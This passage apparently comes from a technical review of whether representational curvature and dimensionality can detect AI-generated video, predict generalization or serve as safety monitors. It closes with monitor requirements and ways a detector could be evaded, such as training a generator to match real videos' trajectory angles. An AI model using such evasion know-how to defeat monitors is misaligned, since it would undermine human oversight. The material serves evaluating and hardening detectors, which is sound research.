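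Cakiroglu and colleagues replaced ReStraV's small neural network with a linear classifier, but this probably isn't the main reason for the low score, because a linear classifier also did well in the original study, with an AUROC of 0.95. They also cite *Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection* (Michels, Jorissen and Michiels, 2026), which found that a single feature that detects repeated frames comes close to ReStraV's accuracy.

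Converting all clips to 8 frames per second also discards information about motion, so the remaining 0.60 may understate how well curvature can distinguish real from generated videos. On a second collection, AIGVDBench, a classifier trained on the converted clips reached 0.78. A fairer test would compare real and generated videos made at the same high frame rate.

### Forecasting how a network will generalize

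Forecasts of generalization apply to the network as a whole. For example, the comparison of two networks on VGGSound suggested that the one with straighter paths gave steadier predictions, but steady predictions can still be inaccurate on new data.

Ye's 2026 dissertation, *Towards Understanding Robust Neural Coding Through Representational Geometry*, reports that training PredNet to predict the next video frame produces representations that have low dimensionality and low curvature and generalize better to out-of-distribution inputs. In the primary visual cortex of mice, the dimensionality and curvature of responses to striped patterns also correlated with how well a linear decoder generalized.

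The reasoning resembles that for linear extrapolation. Suppose researchers fit a decoder to neural responses to stripes tilted 0 to 45 degrees, then test it on stripes tilted 60 degrees. The decoder can read the new tilt correctly if the responses continue along the same line, but will misread it if they bend away.

The PredNet result may be compatible with the finding by Harrington and colleagues that the network's hidden layers straighten videos very little, although the two seem to conflict. Harrington and colleagues compared curvature in the hidden layers with curvature in the pixels, and training could lower the former considerably without bringing it below the latter. Training also changes much more than geometry, so it's hard to say whether low curvature, low dimensionality or something else improved generalization.

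In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (ICLR 2026), Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues looked for warning signs using only familiar data. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate, weight decay and random seed, then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its features to recognize the classes of CIFAR-100. This tests whether the features are useful for new classes, but not whether the original classifier copes with unfamiliar images.

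The best predictors included the effective dimensionality of each class, which measures how many directions the features of its images occupy. Within five architectures, its correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 was between 0.68 and 0.95. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a weaker predictor, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.76. Chou and colleagues attribute poor transfer to too much compression. A network that only has to distinguish cats from dogs can discard the fur pattern, but a later classifier might need that pattern to distinguish leopards from tigers.

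They also applied this idea to 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. Their geometric measures predicted which set would transfer better to nine other image collections with 73% accuracy. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy, which was always the newer one, was right only 37% of the time, so always choosing the older set would have been right about 63% of the time. The older weights also had higher dimensionality in 14 of the 15 pairs for which the researchers list it. Much of the measures' success may therefore come from identifying the older training recipe.

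### Does curvature add anything to dimensionality?

Ye's results favor low dimensionality, while those of Chou and colleagues favor high dimensionality, but the tasks differ. Reading a new value of a familiar property, such as tilt, is easier if the responses stay on one line. Learning new classes requires features that keep details the old classes didn't need. So neither high nor low dimensionality is a sign of good generalization across tasks.

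Curvature and dimensionality are often related, because a path that keeps going straight occupies only one dimension. But a path that repeatedly reverses along a line turns sharply and still occupies one dimension, while a path that turns gently around a large circle occupies two. Curvature could therefore add information that dimensionality lacks, but Chou and colleagues didn't include it among the markers they compared. One could test this by checking whether adding curvature to a model that predicts generalization from dimensionality improves its predictions for networks that weren't used to fit it.

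Until someone shows such an improvement, dimensionality is the more practical measure. It can be calculated from any set of still images, whereas curvature requires a sequence. ImageNet networks that are more accurate on familiar images also tend to have higher dimensionality when it is measured over all classes together.

A trajectory through a network's layers can be measured without sequential data. *RADAR* (2026) uses the angles and relative distances between layers to estimate how well the network will transfer to a new kind of data. Comparing different networks this way requires care, because residual connections and norm growth also affect these trajectories.

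### Holonomy as an alternative

In *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) propose measuring a different kind of curvature. If you carry an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole, without ever turning it relative to the ground, it ends up pointing 90 degrees from its original direction. On a flat table, a round trip would leave its direction unchanged. The net rotation, called holonomy, shows that the surface is curved.

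To measure holonomy in a network, they change an image in 12 small steps that lead back to the original. For each step, they find the rotation that best aligns the features of similar images before and after it. They then combine the 12 rotations into a net rotation and convert it to a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike a turning angle, which describes the bend in one path, holonomy is meant to show whether features depend on the route taken through the inputs.

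They compared four ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives holonomy in ten-millionths.

| Training | Holonomy | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.5 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Softened labels | 3.0 | 81% | 35% | 58% |
| Blended images | 3.2 | 74% | 23% | 50% |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 12% | 68% | 12% |

Across the four averages, holonomy correlates at 0.94 with accuracy under attack and at −0.96 with accuracy on corrupted images. Both figures depend heavily on the adversarially trained network, whose accuracy on clean images is barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Its 68% accuracy under attack is also suspicious, because an attack should lower accuracy. After the researchers controlled for clean accuracy in the individual networks, the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.28 for two kinds of attack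 and 0.03 for corrupted images, and none was statistically significant.

A more basic problem is that the published formula aligns two identical sets of features, since both use the same images and the same center. The best rotation from a set of points to itself is no rotation, so every network should have a holonomy of exactly zero. The values in the table are about the size of rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. On another network, even a loop of size zero, which can't contain any rotation, gave a value of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. Unless the researchers' code differs from the formula, these results don't show that holonomy measures anything about robustness.

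### What a safety monitor would need

An automatic monitor would need a threshold fixed in advance, a known false alarm rate, a signal that carries over to other models, and evidence that the signal remains useful after training that acts on it. Researchers have tested the first three only in part.

Wang and colleagues tested fixed thresholds, but they chose each one using examples of the same kind of unfamiliar problem it was meant to detect. The thresholds caught an average of 95% of new "far" problems and 90% of new "near" ones, though only 74% in one "near" set. They report no false alarms at these thresholds. Dadalto and colleagues' score is more practical in this respect because its threshold can be set using only familiar images, for example to accept 95% of them.

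False alarms are best documented for ReStraV's features. Cakiroglu and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of the real clips in the training collection, then applied it to other real clips. A detector trained on GenVidBench flagged 3% to 5% of the clips in most collections, but 28% of those in MSR-VTT, which was distributed at 3 frames per second. One trained on AIGVDBench flagged 90% of MSR-VTT. Resampling AIGVDBench's own real clips to 8 frames per second raised that detector's false alarms from 5% to 72%, so a harmless change in how a video is stored can make the threshold unreliable.

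A detector can miss most generated clips from a new collection even when its false-alarm rate stays low. The detector trained on GenVidBench caught 92% of generated clips there but only 22% on AIGVDBench, while its false-alarm rate stayed at 5%. Resetting the threshold on real clips from each new collection brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but lowered the average detection rate in these transfers from 39% to 22%. WaveRep, a detector based on traces in the pixels, caught at least 93% in both directions, although its training had included two of AIGVDBench's generators.

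ReStraV's performance also varies between generators. *ATSS* (2026) retested it and reported a score of 100 out of 100 on videos from Pika but 41 on those from Stable Video Diffusion. Internò and colleagues had reported 94% accuracy for Stable Video Diffusion on a different benchmark.

Thresholds in degrees don't carry over between encoders either. Lee and colleagues found much more curved paths in DINOv2 than in CroBo on the same real videos, and with X-CLIP the difference between real and generated videos is reversed. The volatility score worked in both language models Wang and colleagues tried, but each needed its own reference data. An optional smoothing step raised the AUROC for "far" problems in GPT2-XL from 0.93 to 0.97, but in Llama2-7B it lowered the AUROC for "near" problems from 0.93 to 0.57.

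The remaining requirement, that straightness still tracks performance when systems are optimized for it, is the hardest to meet. Internò and colleagues warn that developers could train a video generator to evade their detector. *Improving Temporal Consistency and Fidelity at Inference-time in Perceptual Video Restoration* (2025) already straightens the trajectories of restored videos during generation to make motion look more natural. Optimizing for straightness can increase it while harming performance, as when strong straightening ruined LeWorldModel's planning on PushT.

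None of the detection studies here tested its detector against a model trained to evade it. One could do this by training a video generator to match the trajectory angles of real videos in DINOv2. If ReStraV then failed but a detector using another encoder still worked, combining several encoders might make a usable monitor. If both failed, curvature would be useful only as long as developers had no reason to optimize it.
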